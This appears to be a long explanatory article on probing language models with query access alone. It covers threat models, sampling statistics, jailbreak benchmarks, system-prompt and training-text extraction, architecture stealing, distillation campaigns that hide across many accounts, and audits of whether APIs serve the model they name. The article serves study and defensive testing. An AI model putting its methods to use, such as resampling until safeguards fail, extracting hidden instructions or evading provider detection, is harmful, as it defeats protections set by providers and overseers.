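# Probing Language Models for Failures with Query Access Alone

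## What is a query-only threat model?

A query-only threat model describes someone who can only send inputs to a language model and read its outputs. That person has no copy of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), cannot observe its internal computation, and has not seen the text it was trained on. Almost everyone who uses a commercial chatbot is in this position, and so are many of the researchers who look for its weaknesses. The older term for this in computer security is black-box access.

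### What the caller sees

A language model takes one text, the prompt, and returns another, the reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software around it draws one, so two people who send the same prompt may get different replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a paper on checking which model a company really serves, writes the probability of a reply as π(y | x; φ), where y is the reply, x is the prompt, and φ is the decoding settings. One setting, the temperature, controls how often the draw differs from the most likely wording.

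A caller usually reaches a company's model through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program sends requests to another. In the setting of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, each call returns one reply and costs money. The distribution behind the reply stays hidden, and the caller can learn about it only by asking again. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) spells out the estimate for a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The caller sends the same text m times and counts:

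estimated probability of token y = (number of draws that gave y) / m

Repeated sampling works well for common outcomes and badly for rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in a thousand draws, a caller who sends that prompt 100 times has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing the answer at least once.

Some of what the model writes is hidden too. Many current models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the company bills callers for this reasoning and reports its length, but shows at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw reasoning of the Claude models and that many of them return no reasoning by default. Callers can request a summary, but a different model writes it, so a tester sees only that model's account of the reasoning.

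### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of an adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities and budget. The first three come from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) define an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and capability to manipulate the data. Anyone who tests by queries must also set a budget and a rule for success.

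Biggio and Roli classify an attacker's goal by whether the attack targets a specific set of inputs or is indiscriminate and can target any input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists four objectives for attacks on systems that generate text: disrupting the service, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on use. A prompt written to get around those restrictions is called a jailbreak.

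Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the system performs, and can guess from that what kind of data it was trained on. Similarly, a chatbot's users know that it follows instructions in ordinary language, and they can often read the company's usage policy.

In a query-only threat model, the attacker can only send prompts to the model. NIST treats this capability as separate from control over the training data, the model, or the documents and web pages the model will read. It also notes that query access varies, since some services let the caller adjust the decoding settings or request several replies at once.

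The query budget is the number of queries, tokens or dollars the adversary may use. Almost any claim about what queries can achieve depends on how many are allowed.

The success criterion determines which replies count as successful attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the success rates in earlier papers on jailbreaks, partly because the papers defined success differently. Some counted any reply that did not explicitly refuse. Others required a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieved the harmful purpose. The person, rule or model that applies the criterion is called the judge.

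The kind of access someone has to a model determines which methods they can use. The definitions of access below follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

| Access | What the person can do | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (query-only) | Send inputs and read outputs | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search guided by replies |
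| Grey-box | The same, with some internal information such as token probabilities | Search guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | See weights, activations (the values computed inside the model during a run) and gradients (how the output shifts with each small change), and fine-tune, meaning train the model further | Attacks computed from gradients, study of internal mechanisms, tests for dormant abilities |
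| Outside-the-box | Consult material around the model: training data, documentation, logs, staff | Review of the data and of the developer's methods |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the three levels of access to the model, because someone could have the training records without being able to inspect the model's internals.

Authors disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Biggio and Roli count an attacker who receives confidence scores as black-box. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) in effect does the same, because its black-box group includes an API setting that callers could exploit to recover token probabilities. Casper and colleagues class access to probabilities as grey-box. Their definition suits language models better, because a company can withdraw the probabilities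 without changing the rest of the service. OpenAI did roughly this. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for the tokens of a prompt around September 2023, and that a further change in March 2024 made the known workaround much more expensive.

### The target, and what counts as a failure mode

The target is the system being tested, which may be a bare model or a whole deployed system. Companies rarely offer a model alone. They add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that users don't normally see, and often safeguards, which are filters, monitors and blocking systems that inspect inputs and outputs. Verma and colleagues also list retrieval systems and error correction as layers, and argue that testers should examine the entire application. A test also needs a harness,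 meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the tester runs the model. The same weights can behave differently in a different harness.

Casper and colleagues observe that black-box access makes these components hard to tell apart. If a request for something dangerous is refused, the model may have declined it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. The caller can't tell which happened, but the difference matters because a filter's refusals don't stop anyone who obtains the model without the filter. People who run a model on their own machine can remove that doubt by leaving the filters off, even if they otherwise restrict themselves to queries.

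One bad reply is also weak evidence about the target, because the reply is a random draw. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. If it gives the right dose the next fifty times it is asked the same question, the tester has found a rare slip. If the error returns whenever the question gives the child's weight in pounds, the tester has found a failure mode, meaning unwanted behaviour that recurs under conditions someone can describe. A developer can act on a failure mode. To distinguish one from a rare slip, the tester needs more queries, some repeating the prompt and others varying it.

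### An attacker and a tester with the same access

An attacker typically has one aim, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and stops at the first prompt that works, while a tester keeps going after the first success to build a list of weaknesses. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers act as testers themselves and simulate attacks before release, since a designer who waits for real attacks can only respond after they happen. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to rerunning existing software tests, and compare red teaming, in which people play the adversary to find weaknesses, to discovering new bugs and writing tests for them.

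Attackers and testers need different measures. Attackers care about the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or listed harmful requests that produce a failure. An attacker who tries one request 100 times and gets one harmful answer has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by requests. Testers care more about coverage, which is how much of the range of possible failure modes they have reached. A high success rate on a single trick adds almost nothing to coverage.

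A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. This is a problem for testers but mostly not for attackers. A provider could also deliberately detect test prompts and send them to another model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* requires test prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. Official evaluators sometimes get broader black-box access, such as a version of the model with its safeguards off, but they too see only replies.

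### From altered images to queries alone

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In 2004 and 2005, researchers were already showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording would get it past a spam filter. Hayase and colleagues start their history with the discovery of adversarial examples in image recognition, a starting point that Biggio and Roli regard as the field's main misconception about itself. According to NIST, the method changed in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to compute the alteration. This worked on neural networks as well as on simpler models, but it required white-box access.

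The first way around that requirement was transfer, in which an attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model, where the gradients are available, and then tries it on the target. This often succeeds because separately trained models tend to share weaknesses, but transfer rarely forces one specific wrong answer. Researchers then turned to attacks that query the target itself, some using its confidence scores and others only the final label. Hayase and colleagues note that query-based attacks on image classifiers could reach nearly 100% success at producing a chosen error with a few thousand queries.

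Attacks on language models developed in much the same sequence, though text is harder to work with because it comes in discrete pieces and does not allow tiny adjustments. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to build adversarial text on Vicuna, a freely available model, and transferred it to commercial ones. According to Hayase and colleagues, this worked in 46% of cases on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but in only 2% on Claude, for which Vicuna was a poor stand-in. Hayase and colleagues' own attack queried the target directly. They tried to elicit 574 exact harmful strings from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and succeeded with 79.6% of them, spending at most ten cents on each. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are not a guide to current ones. The attack also needed token probabilities, which makes it grey-box by the definitions above.

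A caller who receives only text can still run a looser kind of search, in which a person or a second language model reads the reply and rewrites the prompt. Hayase and colleagues call such methods weaker than their own, mainly because these methods do not make a model output an exact string. That limitation matters little for most purposes, since someone who wants a harmful answer seldom cares about its precise wording.

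### A real threat model, line by line

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark's threat model is short, and nearly every phrase in it excludes something.

In a query-only threat model, the target is a text-based service that users can reach, and testers interact with it only through the prompt. Maple and colleagues' benchmark does not depend on what lies behind the prompt, so they can run it on a bare model or on a system with safeguards, which they expect to withstand the tests better. Its first release covers eight models with public weights. They left closed commercial models for later, partly to keep control of the test prompts and partly because a company's terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

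The adversary cannot see the model's weights, training data, system prompts or hidden configurations, or how the safety filters work. The adversary also cannot see output probabilities, so this is black-box access in the strict sense.

The adversary can "submit a single prompt" and observe the response. They may change the prompt's content, structure, ordering or representation. Each exchange is stateless, so nothing carries over to the next. The adversary therefore gets only one query and cannot learn from a refusal and try again.

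That last restriction is less severe than it sounds, because the prompt is developed in advance. Maple and colleagues took known attacks, tried different configurations of each on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. Some of the attacks also query a model repeatedly while constructing a prompt. Because this work is done mostly on models other than the targets, the benchmark largely tests whether attacks transfer between models. Maple and colleagues disclose one lapse, in which a model that helped generate one of the attacks was also among the eight targets.

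The goal is to get past the safety controls in any of eleven hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate and privacy. Each category has 24 seed prompts that plainly state a harmful request, 264 in all. The testers send every seed unchanged and in disguised forms, and compare the results. An attack succeeds if the reply violates a published standard. In most categories, a reply does so if it endorses the harmful act, treats it as routine, or gives information that materially helps someone carry it out.

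Across the eight models, the violation rate rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% under attack. An automated judge decided which replies were violations, and its error rates are hard to reconcile with these totals. It flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set as violations. At that rate, no model could have scored much below 38% on the benchmark. The judge must have erred far less often in the main run, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but how much less is unclear. The rise under attack is better evidence than either percentage alone, though the judge's errors may differ between plain and disguised prompts.

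Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude multi-turn conversations, attacks that adapt to the model's replies, images, models that use tools or act as agents, attempts to extract the system prompt, and any interference with training. They develop no new attacks. They also leave out specialised advice, because their standard requires only a disclaimer there and someone trying to jailbreak a model is already ignoring disclaimers. The benchmark would therefore not register a wrong dose of children's medicine, however often a model gave it. It measures how well eight models withstand known tricks aimed at known harms, which is useful but much narrower than searching for any failure the models might have.

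### The example campaign

A test prompt is a single input sent to see how the target behaves, and a campaign is a bounded series of test prompts under one threat model. The calculations in later sections use an invented campaign. A tester has a budget of 10,000 queries and a generator, which might be a set of templates or another language model with fixed instructions. The tester sets up the generator before the first query and never adjusts it. The generator produces 10,000 prompts, each drawn independently. The tester sends each prompt once, in a fresh conversation, and records the reply. A judge then marks each reply as a failure or not.

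The generator defines a prompt distribution, the rule by which test prompts arise. Write D(x) for the probability that it produces prompt x, p(y | x) for the probability that the target answers with y, and J(x, y) for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The chance that any one query yields a failure is then

q = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) J(x, y)

A model's failure rate is defined only for a given distribution of prompts and a given judge. If the tester swaps the generator for one that produces more prompts about medicines, q changes even though the model has not.

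Because the generator is fixed and the draws are independent, each of the 10,000 queries has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, provided the company does not change the target partway through. The MLCommons prompts are not independent, because many are disguised versions of the same 264 seeds and tend to succeed or fail together. A good tester who had read 5,000 replies would also use them to choose the next prompt, so the chance of success would no longer be the same for every query.

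If q is one in a thousand, the tester should expect about ten failures. The tester can't tell from the count alone whether these are ten different failure modes or the same one ten times.

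## What can someone do with queries alone?

The tester in the example campaign sets up a generator, sends each prompt once and changes nothing along the way. With query access, a caller can also repeat a prompt, revise it after reading the reply, continue a conversation, put the same questions to several models, and have another model write the prompts and score the replies. A system's replies can also reveal facts about it that its owner meant to keep private.

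### Choosing the input

A caller can normally send any text within the service's length limit. Verma and colleagues describe an application's prompt as the widest attack surface, because anyone can use it. One more prompt costs little. Deciding what to ask is harder, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and models handle some subjects much less consistently than others.

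Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and used another model to label every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable but none of the 15 about self-harm were, so a tester who asked only about self-harm would have missed the instability.

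Some applications let users pick only from a fixed list of questions. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) assumes this restriction in its threat model and shows that an attacker can still recover a good deal about the hidden instructions.

### Repeating the same input

If a reply goes wrong with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k replies are fine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

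P(at least one failure in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a p = 1% chance of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in k = 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. On average 100 tries produce one failure, but some sets of 100 produce two or three and others none. A caller who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 300 tries, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

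| Failure rate per reply | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A test that samples one reply per prompt can understate risk. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests, and a model answers each of them 1% of the time. A single pass would find about ten failures, a rate of 1%. That is a fair estimate of the share of replies that go wrong, but someone who sends each request 100 times would get answers to about 630 of them. A single pass would also find a 1% rate for a model that always answers ten of the requests and never answers the other 990, though repeating the requests would not get answers to any more of them.

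In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times at each of several temperatures. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater concludes that tests with three or fewer replies per prompt hide real differences in reliability. The averages don't show how many failures came from prompts that fail only sometimes, because a prompt that fails every time also raises them.

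Larsen found that 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, got at least one reply with a different label from the rest. Even at temperature 0, where the software should pick the most likely token every time, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware. Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

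For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time, which is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to know what the model usually does. But an attacker needs only one bad reply. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the request counts as stable under Larsen's measure, yet an attacker who sends it 20 times may well get an answer.

### Diverse response sampling

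In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks. They sampled replies to each request repeatedly and counted an attack as successful if any reply was unsafe. With plain independent sampling, the average success rate was 45% with 16 replies per request, 70% with 64, and over 96% with 1,024. Anyone with query access and enough money could run this part of the experiment on a hosted model.

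The formula holds for a single prompt but overestimates failures when applied to an average failure rate across prompts. On one benchmark, Llama-2 7B gave an unsafe reply to 9% of requests within 16 tries. If every request had the same failure rate, that would imply 31% within 64 tries and almost 100% within 1,024. The measured figures were only 18% and 73%, because failure rates vary and there are some requests that the model almost never answers.

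Plain sampling is also wasteful, because most of the replies are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues' method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, tries to drop the duplicates early. To end with 16 replies, it starts 1,024 of them and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256, extends those, keeps 64, extends those, and finally keeps and completes 16. At each cut it looks for the set that maximises

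average quality + λ × average distance between replies

Quality here is the probability the model assigns to its own wording, distance is difference in meaning, and λ sets the balance between them. The method relies on the observation that an unsafe answer usually means something quite different from a refusal, so it does not look for harmful replies directly.

With 16 finished replies, this method succeeded on 83% of requests, against 45% for plain sampling. With 64, it succeeded on 96%. That is about the same as 1,024 independent replies, but it took only 8% to 29% of the computing time. Hajra and colleagues also retrained a model on the unsafe replies they had found, and its failure rate under 64 plain samples fell from 75% to 24%. Retraining on failures found by plain sampling lowered the rate to 36%.

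The method needs white-box access because it measures distance with the target's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Hajra and colleagues suggest that a caller could measure distance with a separate open model instead, but they leave testing this to future work. The method also has to stop a reply and extend it later, so a service that returns only finished replies would be another obstacle.

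When a test counts a request as failed after one bad reply in many, the same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand, a request with 1,024 safe replies has a 64% chance of counting as a failure.

Repeated sampling alone sometimes misses failures. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B gave at least one unsafe reply to only 15% of requests within 64 independent tries per request, and to 56% within 1,024. When Hajra and colleagues added a few words to each request, the model gave an unsafe reply to 99% of them within 64 tries.

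### Adapting to replies and holding a conversation

A tester who reads each reply can use it to choose the next query. After a vague refusal they may try a different wording, and after a wrong answer about one medicine they can ask about others. This saves queries, sometimes a great many, but as Broadwater notes, adaptive testing does not produce failure rates that can be compared across models. Suppose a tester finds a dosing error and sends 200 more prompts about doses, and the model fails on 80 of them. That 40% failure rate depends as much on the tester's choice of prompts as on the model.

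In a conversation, the model's own earlier replies become part of its input. A caller can approach a subject gradually, or ask for a long document a piece at a time. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a program that chose among conversational tactics to extract models' hidden instructions. The program needed an average of 4.8 turns for closed commercial models and 1.3 for models that hobbyists had modified.

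Long conversations are expensive because the software generally resends the whole exchange at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, 20 turns send 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens, while 20 separate prompts of the same size send 10,000. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes. The 20 turns are also closer to one trial than to 20, since an early refusal affects all the later turns.

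### Comparing models

Someone who asks many models the same questions can learn about a new model from how closely it resembles the others. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how far apart the models were. They then used a new model's position among its neighbours to predict how often jailbreaks would work on it.

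With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the best forecast identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where a perfect forecast would score 1 and guessing about 0.25. The new model's own failure count carried 84% of the weight in that forecast. With a single prompt, it carried only 17%, and the forecast relied mostly on comparison with other models. Harmless prompts located a model relative to others about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester can get a first estimate without asking for anything dangerous.

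The saving depends on somebody having already tested the other models in full. The judge used for the 0.94 result also counted almost any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so the method is partly predicting how often a model refuses in standard words.

### Using a second model to write and score prompts

A second language model can write 10,000 varied prompts and read 10,000 replies in a reasonable time, which no person can do. It can also read a refusal and propose the next attempt, which is how many automated search methods work. This requires extra model calls and makes the search depend on the second model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that a helper model may refuse to assist, or start refusing after an update. Hajra and colleagues warn that a search guided by a judge model will miss the failures that the judge does not recognise.

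Repeating a request can work better than a more complex search. Hajra and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP, two well-known methods in which one model rewrites prompts for another. On Qwen2.5-7B and one benchmark, PAIR succeeded on 29% of requests and TAP on 26%. Sending each original request 16 times succeeded on 49% and took less computing time. The test covered only one small model, and both methods judged only a single reply to each prompt they wrote. Still, anyone who reports results from a complex search should also report what repetition finds with the same budget.

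### What replies disclose about hidden instructions

Companies often treat system prompts as confidential, but a system prompt shapes every reply. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to infer a prompt from the replies it produced, without token probabilities or adversarial queries. Given 64 replies from a chat version of Llama-2, the trained model reproduced the original prompt exactly in 21% of cases. Otherwise it usually came close in meaning, with an average similarity of 96.7 out of 100. That scale is generous, because cruder attacks that never recovered the exact prompt still averaged 85.8. For system prompts, they used replies to only four ordinary questions, which a provider could hardly distinguish from normal use.

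Zheng and colleagues more directly questioned models about their instructions. They gave their program 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models and report success on all of them. They counted a model as a success if repeated answers, and answers to different kinds of question, agreed to a set degree, which did not require checking the answers against the real prompt. A model with no hidden instructions might pass by consistently describing how it generally behaves, and about a quarter of the models named the wrong developer. The best evidence that the method recovers real prompts comes from one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the recovered text closely matched a copy found in the software. In a separate experiment with known prompts, instructing models not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6%.

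### What replies disclose about training text

Models memorise parts of their training data, and a caller can sometimes extract these parts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, without access to token probabilities. They gave each model the opening of a book and tried to get it to produce the rest. Two models complied when asked, and two refused until the researchers found a wording that worked. The results below are from the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and count only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

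| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusal | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have wrongly reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not reproduce the book, but with more attempts it produced nearly all of it. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open model was known to have memorised, so their results are not typical of books in general. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They could also check the output against the books. A caller looking for private text they have never seen would have trouble telling memorised text from text the model made up.

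The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### What token probabilities disclose about architecture

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered internal details of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack, which they call black-box, is grey-box by the definitions used here because it relied on services that returned token probabilities and let callers adjust the score of chosen tokens.

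The result follows from how a language model ends. Its last step takes h internal numbers, g(p), computed from the prompt p, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

A model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while its width, h, is only a few thousand. Each reply comes with a very long list of scores, but these lists can vary in only h independent ways. Once a caller has collected more than h lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the caller can find h by seeing when this starts to happen. Knowing h helps the caller estimate the model's overall size.

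For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its entire final matrix would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not reveal any earlier layers. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

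A caller who sees only the model's text can estimate probabilities by repeated sampling, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many queries. If the interface also returns probabilities, the caller doesn't need those extra queries.

### Enough behaviour to train an imitation

A caller can also collect replies in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. This copies the original model's behaviour but not its weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output and notes that distillation is not illegal.

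Querying a model can still break its provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The exchanges targeted abilities including coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

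In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, but the count doesn't show how much the querying improved the resulting models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

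### What limits the caller

Carlini and colleagues distinguish token cost from query cost. Token cost is the amount of text sent and received, which roughly determines the bill. Query cost is the time the work takes, since most services limit how often users can send requests. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, the example campaign costs $100. A 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand failure on each of 200 prompts would take about 600,000 queries and cost $6,000. At 60 queries a minute, the example campaign takes under three hours and the 600,000 queries take about a week. Sixteen million queries would take half a year, which helps explain why someone would open thousands of accounts.

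The provider may also notice the queries. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and for very large volumes of similar prompts aimed at a narrow range of abilities. Spreading the queries across many accounts helps to hide them. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and one reseller mixed such queries with unrelated customers' requests. A provider can close an account it suspects, and the US agencies also recommend subtly altering the replies to make them less useful for training.

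That advice creates a problem for honest testers, whose campaigns can look much the same to the provider. A tester who sends thousands of similar prompts might unknowingly receive altered replies, and would then be measuring a system that ordinary users never use. Telling the provider in advance avoids this, but also lets the provider treat the test specially.

Even with unlimited money and no interference, a caller learns about the inside of a model only through its effect on the output. Carlini and colleagues tested their method for estimating a model's width on GPT-2 Small, an open model with a width of 768, and got 757. The estimate was lower because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, so no number of queries of this kind would reveal the other eleven.

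## How does testing a hosted model differ from testing one on your own machine?

Suppose two testers send the example campaign's 10,000 prompts to the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. One uses a company's API, and the other runs a copy on their own machine. Both follow the query-only rule, but the tester with the local copy knows which model and settings produced the replies, while the tester using the API has to rely on what the company says about most of that.

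### What the host controls

| | Hosted model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The company can change it without notice | Stays the same until the tester replaces the files |
| Standing instructions | The company may add a hidden system prompt | The tester writes them or leaves them out |
| Safeguards | Filters may block a prompt or a reply | None, unless the tester adds some |
| Sampling settings | Only those the API offers, with defaults that vary by company | All of them |
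| Chat template | The company applies it | The tester applies it, and can get it wrong |
| Numerical precision | The company chooses it and may not disclose it | The tester chooses it |
| Repetition | Rate limits and a bill | As much as the hardware allows |
| Records | The company can log every prompt | The prompts stay with the tester |

The chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A model learns one template in training, and using the wrong one can make it behave oddly. Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Quantization cuts this from 16 bits to 8 or 4, so the model needs less memory to run, but its replies change somewhat.

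If a company updates a hosted model without notice during a test, the measured failure rate can describe neither version. For example, if the company replaces the model halfway through the example campaign and the failure rate drops from 0.2% to 0.1%, the tester should expect 15 failures in 10,000 replies, which gives an estimate of 0.15%. Testers can at least date their results. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) ran one text-only protocol on three hosted models and a small local one, and reported the test period as 20 August to 10 September 2025. Schwarz calls the results a snapshot of that time and configuration and claims no knowledge of how the companies routed the requests.

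Differences in settings can also skew comparisons between hosted and local models. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had three hosted models and one local model each try 100 times to break into a deliberately vulnerable server that Erdem owned. Erdem meant to run them all at a temperature of 0.3, but the code never passed a temperature to Anthropic's API, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. To save tokens, the hosted models also received only about the last five exchanges, while the local model received the whole conversation. The local model reused passwords it had found earlier in 57% of its runs, compared with 49%, 0% and 0% for the hosted models. Erdem can't say how much of that difference comes from the unequal histories rather than the models.

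A local copy avoids most of these problems, but it is not the product people use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run themselves, and on OpenAI's models, which were capable and had a huge number of users. They describe this as a choice between studying a system that affects millions of people and studying one they can access well enough to test rigorously.

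### Using only queries when the weights are available

Someone with a local copy of a model could compute gradients or inspect activations, but many testers just send it prompts and read the replies, as they would with a hosted model. One reason is to make results comparable across models. Schwarz could use the same protocol on hosted and local models only because the protocol needed nothing but text. If a tester attacked the local model with gradients and the hosted ones with prompts, a higher failure rate for the local model might reflect the stronger attack.

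Another reason to test with queries alone is that some adversaries have no other access. An ordinary user could run into a failure that plain text triggers. But a criminal who has downloaded the weights can also fine-tune them, so a query-only test understates what that person can do.

Queries are also simpler because the same script works on any model that takes and returns text, and the tester doesn't need to understand the model's architecture. This simplicity matters in public events such as OpenAI's contest to find failures in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model.

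Testing with queries alone is much less efficient than testing with access to the weights. With the weights, a tester can find the probability that a model will answer a prompt with a particular sentence in a single pass, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Someone relying on sampling would need about three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million sentence at least once. Queries alone also rule out the diverse sampling method of Hajra and colleagues, which reads the model's hidden states. A tester with a local copy, however, can start with queries and later examine the model's internals to investigate a failure they found.

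### Does the API serve the model it names?

Large open-weight models are often impractical to run at home. The smallest setup that Kimi K2's official guide recommends for full context length has 16 data-centre GPUs, according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent. Most people who want such a model rent it from a third-party host. The host might run an older version, quantize the model without saying so, or substitute a cheaper model and still return the requested name. A host with many machines might alter the model on only some of them. It might also run the right weights with slightly different software.

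The Rank-Based Uniformity Test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, looks for such differences by comparing the host's replies with those of a genuine local copy.

1. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and sends each one to the API once.
2. The tester sends each prompt to the local copy 100 times, with the same settings.
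3. The local copy scores every reply. For each token, it lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely and finds the token's position in that list. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a reply full of unlikely words scores high.
4. For each prompt, the tester works out where the API's reply falls among the m = 100 local ones: r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with the same score) / m. U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
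5. The tester checks whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the values of r bunch near 1, the API is using words that the genuine model finds unlikely. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

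ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For n = 100, the formula compares the sorted values with 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The tester concludes that the models differ if an ω² this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

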